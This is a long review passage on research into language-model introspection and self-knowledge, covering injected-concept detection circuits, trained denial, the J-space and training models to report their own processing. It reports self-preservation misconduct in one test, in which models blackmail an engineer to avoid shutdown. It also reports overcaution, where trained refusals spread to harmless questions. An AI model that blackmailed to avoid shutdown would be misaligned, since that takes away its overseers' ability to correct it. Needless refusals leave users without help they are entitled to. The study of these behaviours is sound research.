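In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Lindsey and four colleagues looked for the parts of a network that produce its answer when it is asked about an injected thought. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma-3-27B, which at their usual settings detected an injection in about 40 per cent of trials and never reported one when there was none. They used separately trained approximations of the network's layers to break its activity into features, which are patterns that often stand for something recognizable.

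They first picked the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No" just before the answer, and called them gates. Many of these also respond to ordinary text in which someone is about to answer "no" to a question. The typical gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as an injection gets stronger.

Macar's team then left the injection in place but reset the gates to the values they have without one. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1 per cent of trials. Running both tests on the 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" made almost no difference. Gemma seems to report an injection mainly because its usual "No" has been suppressed.

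Hundreds of thousands of other features, which Macar's team call evidence carriers, switch the gates off. Most are in the layers just after the injection, and each becomes more active as the activations move further in one particular direction. Some relate to the injected concept, such as features that respond to geological terms when the concept is "granite". Others are more general and respond to exclamations or abrupt turns in informal writing. In tests on six concepts, removing all the carriers that act on the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. Removing only a few had little effect on detection.

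This arrangement resembles the anomaly detector that Lindsey proposed, which he thought must have developed for some purpose other than noticing injections. Some carriers respond to exclamations, so the arrangement might help a model deal with surprising text, but nobody has tested this.

The circuit also helps to answer the objection that injected concepts merely push a model towards "yes". If they did so along a single direction, injecting the opposite would push the model towards "no". Macar's team took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between them, then the same difference reversed. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, Gemma reported a thought both times.

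Naming the concept depends much less on the gates. The team wrote the beginning of Gemma's answer, up to "The thought is about", and let the model finish it. With the gates reset, it still named the right concept 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.7 per cent before. A model that answers "no" may therefore still have the information needed to name the concept.

### Whether something changed, and where

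In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that needs no second model to grade the answers. They gave the model a prompt containing ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to reply with that word's label or with "none". Three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice among the ten. When nothing was injected, they correctly said "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials.

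The team then searched the attention heads, the units that carry information from one word's position to another's. They found 32 heads in each model's middle layers, about 3 or 4 per cent of the total, that influence whether the model reports a change at all. When the team replaced these gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model said "none" more often, although the injection was still there. When they used outputs from an injected run instead, the model named a position even though nothing had been injected.

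In a later layer, one or two router heads influence which position the model names. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one word but forced these heads to attend to the text just after a different word. The second word's position then became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

To see how the two groups work together, they took a run without an injection and gave the gates and the routers outputs from injections at two different words. The answer mostly followed the routers:

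| Model | Names the gates' position | Names the routers' position | Names any one other position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% |

But when the gates had the outputs they produce without an injection, correct information in the routers did not fully restore the reports, so the model could still answer "none" even with the location available.

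The gates also help explain why models report some concepts more reliably than others. Concepts that the models located well changed the signals reaching the gate heads only 8 to 22 per cent more than other concepts did. But the heads picked up these changes 20 to 80 per cent more strongly, because the direction of the changes better matched what the heads respond to.

The two studies use the word "gate" for different parts of the network. Zou and colleagues' gates are attention heads, while Macar's team found that disabling whole attention layers hardly affected detection in Gemma-3-27B. The difference may come from the tasks, since a model that has to say which of ten words changed must carry that information across the text. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so their circuit may describe the easiest cases.

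### Where the "no" comes from

Before post-training, Gemma-3-27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection, and about as often with one. To find out when models learn to tell the difference, Macar's team tested published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of its training. The model still lacked this ability after learning to imitate example answers, and first showed it after direct preference optimization, in which a model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one.

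The model seems to learn detection by comparing answers. When the team trained it on 5,000 pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better, its detection rate rose to 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. When they trained it only on the better answers, its detection rate was 13.5 points below its false-alarm rate. When they shuffled which answer was marked as better, the two rates were nearly equal. Pairs from any single subject area produced some effect, and no subject was essential, so the model cannot have learned detection from examples of introspection. Why comparing answers teaches detection remains unexplained.

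Rubin and colleagues' model could locate a disturbance without any post-training. This is only an apparent contradiction, because they asked the model which sentence had been altered. It just had to choose one, and never had to decide whether to say that nothing had happened.

Post-training can also make a model deny too much. Macar's team suspected that trained denials of thoughts and feelings come from the same habit as refusals of harmful requests, which earlier research had traced largely to a single direction in the activations. When they removed this direction from Gemma, at a weaker injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Further training on answers that affirmed having internal states also raised detection. A learned habit of denial therefore seems to stop the model from reporting much of what it can detect, though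 it also helps prevent false alarms.

### A "yes" that fades before the output

Kulveit's team observed such a denial forming in the Qwen model they tested. A network's final step turns activations into word probabilities. The team applied that step to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, to get a rough estimate of what the model would say if the computation stopped there.

The network has 64 layers, and the injection covered layers 21 to 42. A difference between injected and normal runs appeared at about layer 48. Near layer 60, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. In the output it was 0.3 per cent, barely above the 0.2 per cent without an injection.

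The prompt that raised detection to 39.9 per cent included the summary of Lindsey's paper and an explanation of how a network's earlier activations stay available to later computation. This fits the idea of a trained denial that a good enough argument can overcome. Kulveit's team offer two other explanations for the fading signal: text in which an AI system introspects may be rare in pretraining data, or the model may answer "no" to unfamiliar questions. They did not test any of the three. The effect of removing refusals from Gemma supports the trained-denial explanation, but Gemma is a different model.

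The prompt can't have worked only by making the model readier to say "yes". The false-alarm rate rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, which multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about four. The same change in odds would have raised the rate in the injected runs from 0.3 to about 1.2 per cent, but it rose to 39.9 per cent.

A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that an injection might push the model towards "yes" whenever it is unsure, and the explanation might make it less sure of its denial. Injections changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, the change on these harder questions was larger than on the question about introspection. One result counts against the objection, which is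 that random patterns of the same size had almost no effect on the answers.

Kulveit's team also told the model, falsely, that they had fine-tuned its weights instead of altering its activations. With the same explanation in the prompt, its accuracy was 84 per cent, compared with 70 per cent when they described the method truthfully. Accuracy is the average of its success rates in trials with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The model apparently had some sign of interference but could not tell what kind it was.

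Two larger models responded differently. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, largely because false alarms rose to 97 per cent, so the sceptic is right about that model. Qwen2.5-72B improved from 55 per cent to at least 79 per cent whichever text was added, even one about growing vegetables on a balcony. An accurate explanation of introspection therefore doesn't reliably draw out a hidden report, and isn't always needed to do so.

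### When a choice and a report share a source

A model's report can miss information that the network stores in the wrong place, even when the model hasn't been trained to deny having it. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to choose products on behalf of fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might prefer quiet washing machines and care less about price. Each character had random weights for five features, and the training data included the correct choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the team asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature.

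Early in training, the preferences behind the model's choices already correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the later version relied on changes five or six layers earlier in the network than the early version did. They suspect that the network already has machinery for putting preferences into words, and that a preference stored too late in the network never passes through it.

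An experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supports this. Training all 40 layers taught the model to choose well but not to report its preferences. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate.

They then compared 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choosing also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate models, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. On a measure where 1 would mean that the two tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

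Such a measure could help check a report whose content nobody can verify. For now it can only tell groups of models apart, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate models overlap. All the accurate models were also built on the longer-trained version, so something else that changed during training may explain part of the difference. Atkinson and colleagues add that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but not grounded.

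### What Claude can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues asked which of a model's internal contents it can report. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they found a pattern of activations that, on average across a thousand texts, makes Claude more likely to say that word, now or later. They call the activity made up of a small number of these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives used to find it. Typically about 25 patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

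In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered, its internal pattern for "soccer" was strong. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude said "Rugby". This result is not very surprising, since they had chosen the patterns for their effect on words.

In a stricter test, the researchers used Lindsey's method to make complete representations of concepts. They split each one into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. When they swapped the J-space part for another concept's, the new word appeared among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest at the same strength had this effect in 5 per cent of trials, so most of what Claude represents about a concept hardly affects what it says it is thinking of.

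The clearest evidence comes from information that Claude uses in more than one way. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish.

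An experiment on line length gave a similar result. Claude can continue a text and break its lines at about the right width without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. After they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, Claude answered 65 but still broke its lines in the same places.

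This may help explain why a model can add two numbers by one method and describe another. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space one after another. A model might therefore report the intermediate results of a calculation but not how it did each addition. Nobody has yet tested this on the earlier addition example.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, so it may miss much of what a model could report. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic also says it doesn't know what determines which contents enter the J-space.

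### Ratings that follow the question

In the line-length experiment, numbers entered the J-space only when a question required them. A question can also disturb the state it is meant to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in *Don't Ask* with numeric self-ratings, which some developers use to assess a model's welfare. They had eight open models hold 100 conversations each. After every reply, they asked questions such as how happy the model was on a scale from 0 to 9, and deleted each question and answer before the conversation continued.

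To check the ratings, they trained probes for four states they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They built the wellbeing probe, for example, from the difference between a model's activations when it was told to act happy and when it was told to act sad. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the tone of the replies as expected, so the probes do measure something that affects behaviour, but this doesn't show whether the models feel anything.

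Over a conversation, the probe values for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the model's ratings of all three rose. Where a rating and its probe were clearly related, the probe's value before the question explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in the rating, compared with 13.6 per cent for its value after the question, just as the model began to answer. The question had moved the probe values by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far.

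The ratings did depend on the activations. When Martorell and Bianchi shifted a model's activations along one of the probes, the matching rating changed in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to each of the other three in only 9 of the 32. Llama-3.1-8B's rating of its wellbeing followed the probe for interest far more closely than the one for wellbeing. The ratings also changed little when the question was about how the user seemed to feel. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no better at reporting the state they had been in before the question or at telling one state from another.

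## How can a model be given true facts about itself?

A developer can teach a model who made it and when its training data ends by stating these facts in the system prompt, using question-and-answer examples in post-training, or writing documents about the model and training it on them in the same way as on other text. The model would not learn these facts from access to its own activations.

### What Anthropic tells Claude before a conversation

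Anthropic publishes a version of the system prompt that its chat apps place before each conversation. The version of 9 November 2026, in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), gives the model its name, a list of Anthropic's other current models and the date its reliable knowledge ends, which is the end of May 2026. It also covers events after that date. Anthropic suspended access to two models in June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. In the prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it knows about this "only from this notice" and should confirm it if someone asks.

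A prompt can also cover facts that change during a conversation. Users can switch models halfway through, so an earlier reply may give another model's name and cut-off date. Anthropic tells Claude that such statements "may still be accurate". Without this warning, a model that assumed it had written every earlier reply might repeat the wrong name or apologize for a statement that was correct.

Anthropic instructs Claude to handle gaps in its knowledge differently depending on the question. If a user asks about prices or message limits, Claude should say that it doesn't know and point to a support page. If the user asks who holds a political office, Claude should give the latest name it has, warn that this may be out of date and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims it can't check about events after its training cutoff.

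A developer can correct a prompt in minutes, but somebody has to notice what is outdated. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the prompt's list of models within ten days. The same prompt still calls a safeguard from June "very recent". The safeguard passes some requests meant for Fable to a less capable model, which the prompt identifies as Claude Opus 5 in a quotation from the launch announcement. An earlier copy of the announcement has Claude Opus 4.8 in that sentence. Anthropic may have edited the announcement too, but if it changed only the prompt, Claude is giving users a quotation that never appeared in the announcement.

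A system prompt's main weakness is that it works only where someone has included it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompts published there do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies use Claude, and chats with web search use versions that Anthropic does not publish. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows changes to the prompts, adds that Anthropic does not publish those for its coding and office agents either. A model that depends on the prompt for its name may therefore fail to give it when a customer builds a product with a different prompt.

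A prompt can also hide an error in what a model has learned. When Murray and colleagues placed other questions and answers before a test question, Tülu 3 denied true facts about inventions less often, even when those examples showed the model making the same mistake. Murray and colleagues suspect that any preceding text makes the question less like the short ones in the training data. A developer that tests a model only with its usual prompt could miss errors that appear without it.

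### What a few examples teach

A model keeps the facts it learns in post-training, whatever the prompt contains. It may not need many examples, since 220 prompts were enough to teach Tülu 3 who made it. But a model can learn a broader rule than the developer intended, as Tülu 3 did when it said its own maker had created other companies' models.

The same can happen when a developer teaches a model to withhold something. Tülu 3's training data included several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13. Murray and colleagues found that the model then refused to answer all kinds of harmless questions about the phone, even though it had probably read a good deal about it, since the phone came out about two years before the model's pretraining data ended. A model that learns to keep its own parameter count secret might refuse to discuss any model's parameters.

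Making the model bigger doesn't reliably prevent this. All three versions of Tülu 3 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) picked up the unintended patterns that Murray's team measured, though the smallest did so most consistently. Later stages of post-training strengthened some patterns and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

A trained answer may also depend on small changes in wording. Murray's team asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 2 + 5 = 7 with dozens of different wordings, 20 times each. It always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" but never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A developer that checks a self-report with only one wording could easily get a misleading result.

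Facts in a model's weights go out of date when the developer releases a new version or the world changes, and correcting them takes more training. Until then, developers can put current facts in the prompt. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, Anthropic removed a note about Donald Trump's presidency from Claude's prompt in April 2026 because the new model's training data covered it.

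### Documents about the model

Question-and-answer examples may teach a model to make things up, even if every answer is true. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared such examples with documents for teaching Claude about its constitution. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) describes the constitution as a 20,000-word text on Claude's values and character.

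Kutasov and colleagues used language models to write documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text. Some described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others described how Claude tends to behave or what it prefers. The researchers then had Claude turn each document into a chat by inventing a question that the text, lightly rephrased, would answer. They trained separate models on the documents and the chats. For every style of document, the models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall and of hallucination about the constitution. The scores were closer on open-ended questions about values.

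Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents, and mainly learns from chats how to use it. If a chat shows the assistant stating a fact that the model has never come across, the model might learn that the fact is true, but it might also learn that the assistant is a character who makes up an answer when it doesn't know one. The researchers say they don't fully understand why documents work better. Their hypothesis would help explain the earlier finding that fine-tuning on new information can eventually increase hallucination.

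A model trained on documents about Claude may learn facts about Claude without learning that it is Claude. After the document training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained when the later chat examples included good answers about values, and Claude Opus 4.5 still had it. A model might therefore learn when Claude's training data ends but give another date when asked about "your" training data. A prompt that names the model could help it connect the two, as could a few examples that use both the name and "you".

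Kutasov and colleagues were mainly interested in Claude's character. One of their tests puts a model in a fictional company where it can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, and Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had done more than memorize it. But those models had generally trained on more documents, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately. Later reinforcement learning improved recall but not the answers to open-ended questions.

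Anthropic's researchers differ in how confident they sound about this kind of training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov's evidence supports this view. Training Claude on dilemmas much like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training on documents and advice to users about ethical dilemmas generalized better.

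Neither Lindsey's remark nor the blackmail test concerns facts such as a training cut-off. A date should be easier to teach than good judgment, because the model only has to recall one right answer. But the model could learn to give the date only in conversations that resemble the training examples, so the developer needs to test it in different ones.

### Learning when to say "I don't know"

For some questions about itself, a model's best answer is that it doesn't know. But a model that learns to give this answer may learn to deny everything, including what it does know. Gemma's trained habit of denial seemed to suppress reports of injected thoughts that it could otherwise detect. Scoring that penalizes errors more than abstentions discourages guessing, but a model also needs examples that show which questions about itself it can answer and which it can't.

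Tülu 3 learned from about 250 prompts to wrongly deny claims about inventions. When Murray and colleagues added examples of true inventions, the wrong denials became less common, but the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims in every case. This suggests that such training data should include true claims as well as false ones.

The 250 prompts belonged to a set of about 11,000 that taught the model to contradict users when appropriate. Leaving out the whole set also made wrong denials less common, so training the model to contradict users in general had contributed to the error. By analogy, training a model to be modest in general might make it deny knowledge it has about itself.

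Another experiment by Murray's team suggests that the proportions of different examples in the training data matter. Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", because 93 per cent of such solutions in its training data ended that way. When the team changed the proportion of examples with the phrase, the model's use of it changed too. If every training question about parameters is answered "I don't know", the model will probably give that answer to other questions about parameters too.

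Suppose a company called Northlake wants to teach its model, Heron, that its training data ends in March 2026. It could write 20 examples of each of these six kinds, in varied wording:

| Question | Answer in the training set | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| When does your training data end? | March 2026. | Giving another model's date |
| When does GPT-4o's training data end? | October 2023. | Giving March 2026 for every model |
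| How many parameters do you have? | I don't know. Northlake hasn't published the number. | Inventing a number |
| How many parameters does Llama-3.3-70B have? | 70 billion. | Refusing to discuss parameters |
| What temperature setting are you running at? | I can't tell, because I don't receive that setting. | Inventing a setting |
| How would a high temperature affect your answers? | My choice of words would be more random. | Refusing to discuss temperature or oneself |

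If the examples included only the two kinds of question that Heron can't answer, every example containing "you" or "your" would end in an abstention, and the simplest rule to learn would be "deny knowing anything about yourself". With the cut-off question added, 40 of the 60 examples containing those words end in abstentions, but so do all the questions about parameters and temperature. With all six kinds, abstentions follow half of the questions about parameters (20 of 40), half of those about temperature (20 of 40) and half of those containing "you" or "your" (40 of 80). No single word then predicts an abstention more than half of the time. To do well on the examples, Heron has to use both the subject of the question and whom it is about.

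Northlake should also use the name "Heron" in some of the cut-off questions, because of the gap between "Claude" and "you". In some of the temperature examples, the system prompt could state the setting, and the right answer would be to repeat it. Otherwise Heron might learn to say that it can't tell even when the prompt contains the answer. Anthropic has dealt with a similar problem in its prompt. According to daily.dev, it gave Claude a way to search for more tools before saying that it lacks an ability.

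Tülu 3's results make it plausible that 120 examples would be enough, but this is a guess. Northlake would have to test Heron with new wordings and with questions about models outside the training set, both with and without its usual prompt. Northlake could also put the cut-off date in documents about Heron and use the examples mainly to teach Heron that those documents describe it.

Heron's answer that it doesn't know its parameter count is honest only if the number is missing from its training data and prompt. If Northlake had included the number and wanted to keep it secret, "I don't know" would be false, and Heron should say that it can't share the number. The answer would also need correcting if Northlake later published the number.

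### When the developer writes the self-description

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its description, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty, under the new version, includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This is what OpenAI wants from its models, but KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

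A model that repeats its developer's description can be accurate without being grounded. This hardly matters when the model is naming its developer, but other descriptions serve the developer's interests. In June 2026, Anthropic told Claude that it was "the most intelligent generally available model", in a prompt reproduced in the company's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). A user who asked Claude to compare itself with a competitor's model might have received this claim as Claude's own judgment. The claim is no longer true because of newer models.

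Claims about a model's fundamental nature are harder to check. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI can decide what the assistant is for. But a model trained to call itself a tool would do so whatever was going on inside it, so its statement would not be evidence that it lacks an inner life.

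Anthropic has also trained models on descriptions of inner states. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories in which AI characters show what they call good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. The narration includes inner monologues and shows how the character ought to experience the situation. Adding the stories to the other documents cut the rates of blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic had a reason to use them that was unrelated to self-reports. But if a model trained on them says that an insult left it calm, it may be describing a real disposition or repeating what such a character would say. Readers can't tell which from its words, and the same is true when a Claude model repeats the constitution's doubts about introspection.

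Developers can take a model's maker and cut-off date from their own records, but they have no such record of its inner states. If they script statements about those states anyway, the model's own statements become harder to use as evidence, because researchers can't tell what it would have said without the script. Publishing the training examples would help. Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's errors about its maker only because Ai2 had released the data, and with similar access researchers could check whether a model's account of its feelings closely follows a text it learned from.

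## Can a model be trained to report its own processing accurately?

Developers have no ready record of what happens inside a model, but researchers can sometimes make one by measuring something about the model from outside, such as how heavily it weighs price when choosing a refrigerator. They then train the model to report the measured value and test whether its reports also improve on matters the training did not cover. The model can't have memorized answers to questions it has never seen, so accurate answers would suggest that it had learned some way of working them out.

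Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, proposed this approach for investigating whether AI systems have states such as pain or desire. They considered existing self-reports useless for that purpose, because models imitate what people write and learn to give the answers raters prefer. They suggested training a model on many questions about itself that researchers can answer, such as how accurate it is on some topic, whether it wrote a given text, or which part of the prompt most influenced its reply. Researchers would keep whole categories of question out of the training. If the model also answered those correctly, the answers nobody can check would deserve more weight.

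A model could answer many of these questions without access to its internal states, so Perez and Long suggested some precautions. Developers could remove descriptions of the model and similar models from its training text, and limit how much it writes before answering so that it can't produce a batch of outputs and study them as an outsider would. They could also train a control model on impersonal versions of the same questions, such as how well people or systems in general do on a mathematics exam. If the first model claimed to have desires in 30 per cent of its answers and the control did so in 10 per cent, training on questions about itself would have tripled the rate. Perez and Long were not confident that the method would work, and they left the experiments to others.

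### How Macbeth chooses a flat

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tried the method on the reasons behind decisions. To know the true reasons, they first trained them into the models, as Atkinson and colleagues did with Gregor Samsa and his washing machines. They made up 100 characters, among them Macbeth, who always chose between flats. Each character had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of five features and chose the option with the higher total:

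score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each w is a weight and each a is a feature's value on a common scale. Suppose only two features matter, and Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. A flat with 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height scores 72 − 32 = 40. A darker flat with 0.6 for light and 0.1 for height scores 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth chooses the darker one.

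GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights best explained those choices. The calculated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely adopted the characters' preferences. In separate conversations, the models had to state how heavily they were weighing each feature. They did not announce a choice in these conversations, so they could not infer the answer from one.

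In a second round of training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The table gives the correlation between the weights a model reported and those that governed its choices.

| What the model reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
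| Trained-in preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Its ordinary preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Its ordinary preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had never learned the preferences, reported weights that correlated with them at only 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense therefore can't explain the results in the first two rows, since a randomly chosen weight is as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones.

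The last two rows test transfer. They cover 100 new characters making new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, for which the models had learned no special preferences. The improvement is large, and the final correlations are not far below the best found in people, about 0.80. But common sense is a good guide to these weights. For example, a model has probably learned that most people prefer a larger flat. Training on reports might have taught the models to express such knowledge as numbers without giving them better access to their own decisions. Giving an outsider the same training and having it estimate the same weights would help to settle this.

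Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. They also point out that all their tests involved weighing features, so the training may not help with other processes.

### Descriptions of activations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on the results of experiments on their activations as well as their answers. In the first of three tasks, they took a pattern from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, inserted it into a model's input as if it were a word, and asked the model what kind of text produced it. If the pattern was active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the correct answer would be "city names". An automated method supplied the correct descriptions.

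They gave several other models the same training. In the table, the first score measures how closely the descriptions matched the correct ones. The second measures how well descriptions of the model's complete activations, which were not part of the training, predicted those activations. Both have a maximum of 100.

| Model describing Llama-3.1-8B | Single patterns | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
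| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a prepared translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B described its own activations better than a model almost nine times its size did. It also learned faster than Qwen. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score on single patterns, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

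But the predecessor did just as well, as we would expect from Song and colleagues' objection about near twins. Similar models represent things in similar ways, so one can use a pattern from the other. Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had to learn to map the pattern onto their own representations, and preparing this mapping in advance greatly improved the larger Llama's scores. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to similarity between activations. The advantage makes training a model on its own activations efficient and effective, but does not show that a model has access to itself that a close relative lacks.

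The other two tasks tested whether a model could predict what would change its answers. In one, Li and colleagues replaced part of the model's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of", and asked the model how its answer would change. In the other, they added a hint to a multiple-choice question and asked whether the answer would change without it. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of the hint cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in about half of them. After training, it predicted its own exact result 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict Qwen's results. On the activation task, the figures were 64.0 and 54.1 per cent. Training can therefore correct much of a model's tendency to deny that hints affect its answers, at least when someone asks about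 a particular hint.

### Would an edited prompt change the answer?

Many things besides hints can change a model's answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) built a wider test from nine kinds of question, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's answer, how often its code would use a certain function, and which of three edits would be most likely to change its mind. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school mathematics problem. With a short misleading statement added to the prompt, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Shown both prompts, each model predicted its answer would stay the same.

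A raw score can make a model look much better at predicting its own behaviour than it is. If edits change a model's answer only 5 per cent of the time, the model can be right 95 per cent of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure skill by subtracting the score of a simple rule that uses only the overall rates. A model that scores 0.97 where the rule scores 0.95 has a skill of 0.02, while one that scores 0.70 where the rule scores 0.50 has a skill of 0.20. The 18 models they tested had some skill, but the most capable models did not always have the most skill.

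To produce training data, a second model proposed edits to prompts from about 100 datasets, some meant to change the first model's answer and others meant to leave it unchanged. The first model then answered both versions, and the result became the correct label. If an edit did not have the intended effect, the second model revised it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the first model for each correct prediction.

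Training on a mixture of these tasks improved the overall skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on held-out datasets. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but unevenly. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers instead of using rewards, performance collapsed on other kinds of question, and adding reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore it. Training on longer conversations, in which the model had to predict how an edit would affect its later behavior, helped Llama and GPT-OSS on the main test but made Qwen worse. Karvonen and colleagues also turned experiments with edited prompts into training data, and their trained models became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer.

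Zeng and colleagues do not regard the improvement as introspection. When they trained Qwen and Llama to estimate how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. A different pair, Qwen and GPT-OSS, showed an advantage for self-prediction. Much of what the models learned was probably general knowledge of how language models react to edits. Li and colleagues' hint experiment therefore needs caution, because Qwen also did better than Llama there and may simply have been the better predictor. However, Li and colleagues also tested Llama as the subject, and they conclude that models generally explain themselves better than other models explain them.

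### Finding an injected concept

A model can't identify a randomly injected concept from knowledge of how language models usually behave, so Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) used concept injection to train models in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They gave a model ten ordinary sentences, injected a concept at one of them, and trained the model to give that sentence's number. The smallest model, a Llama with a billion parameters, was trained on at most about 3,000 examples.

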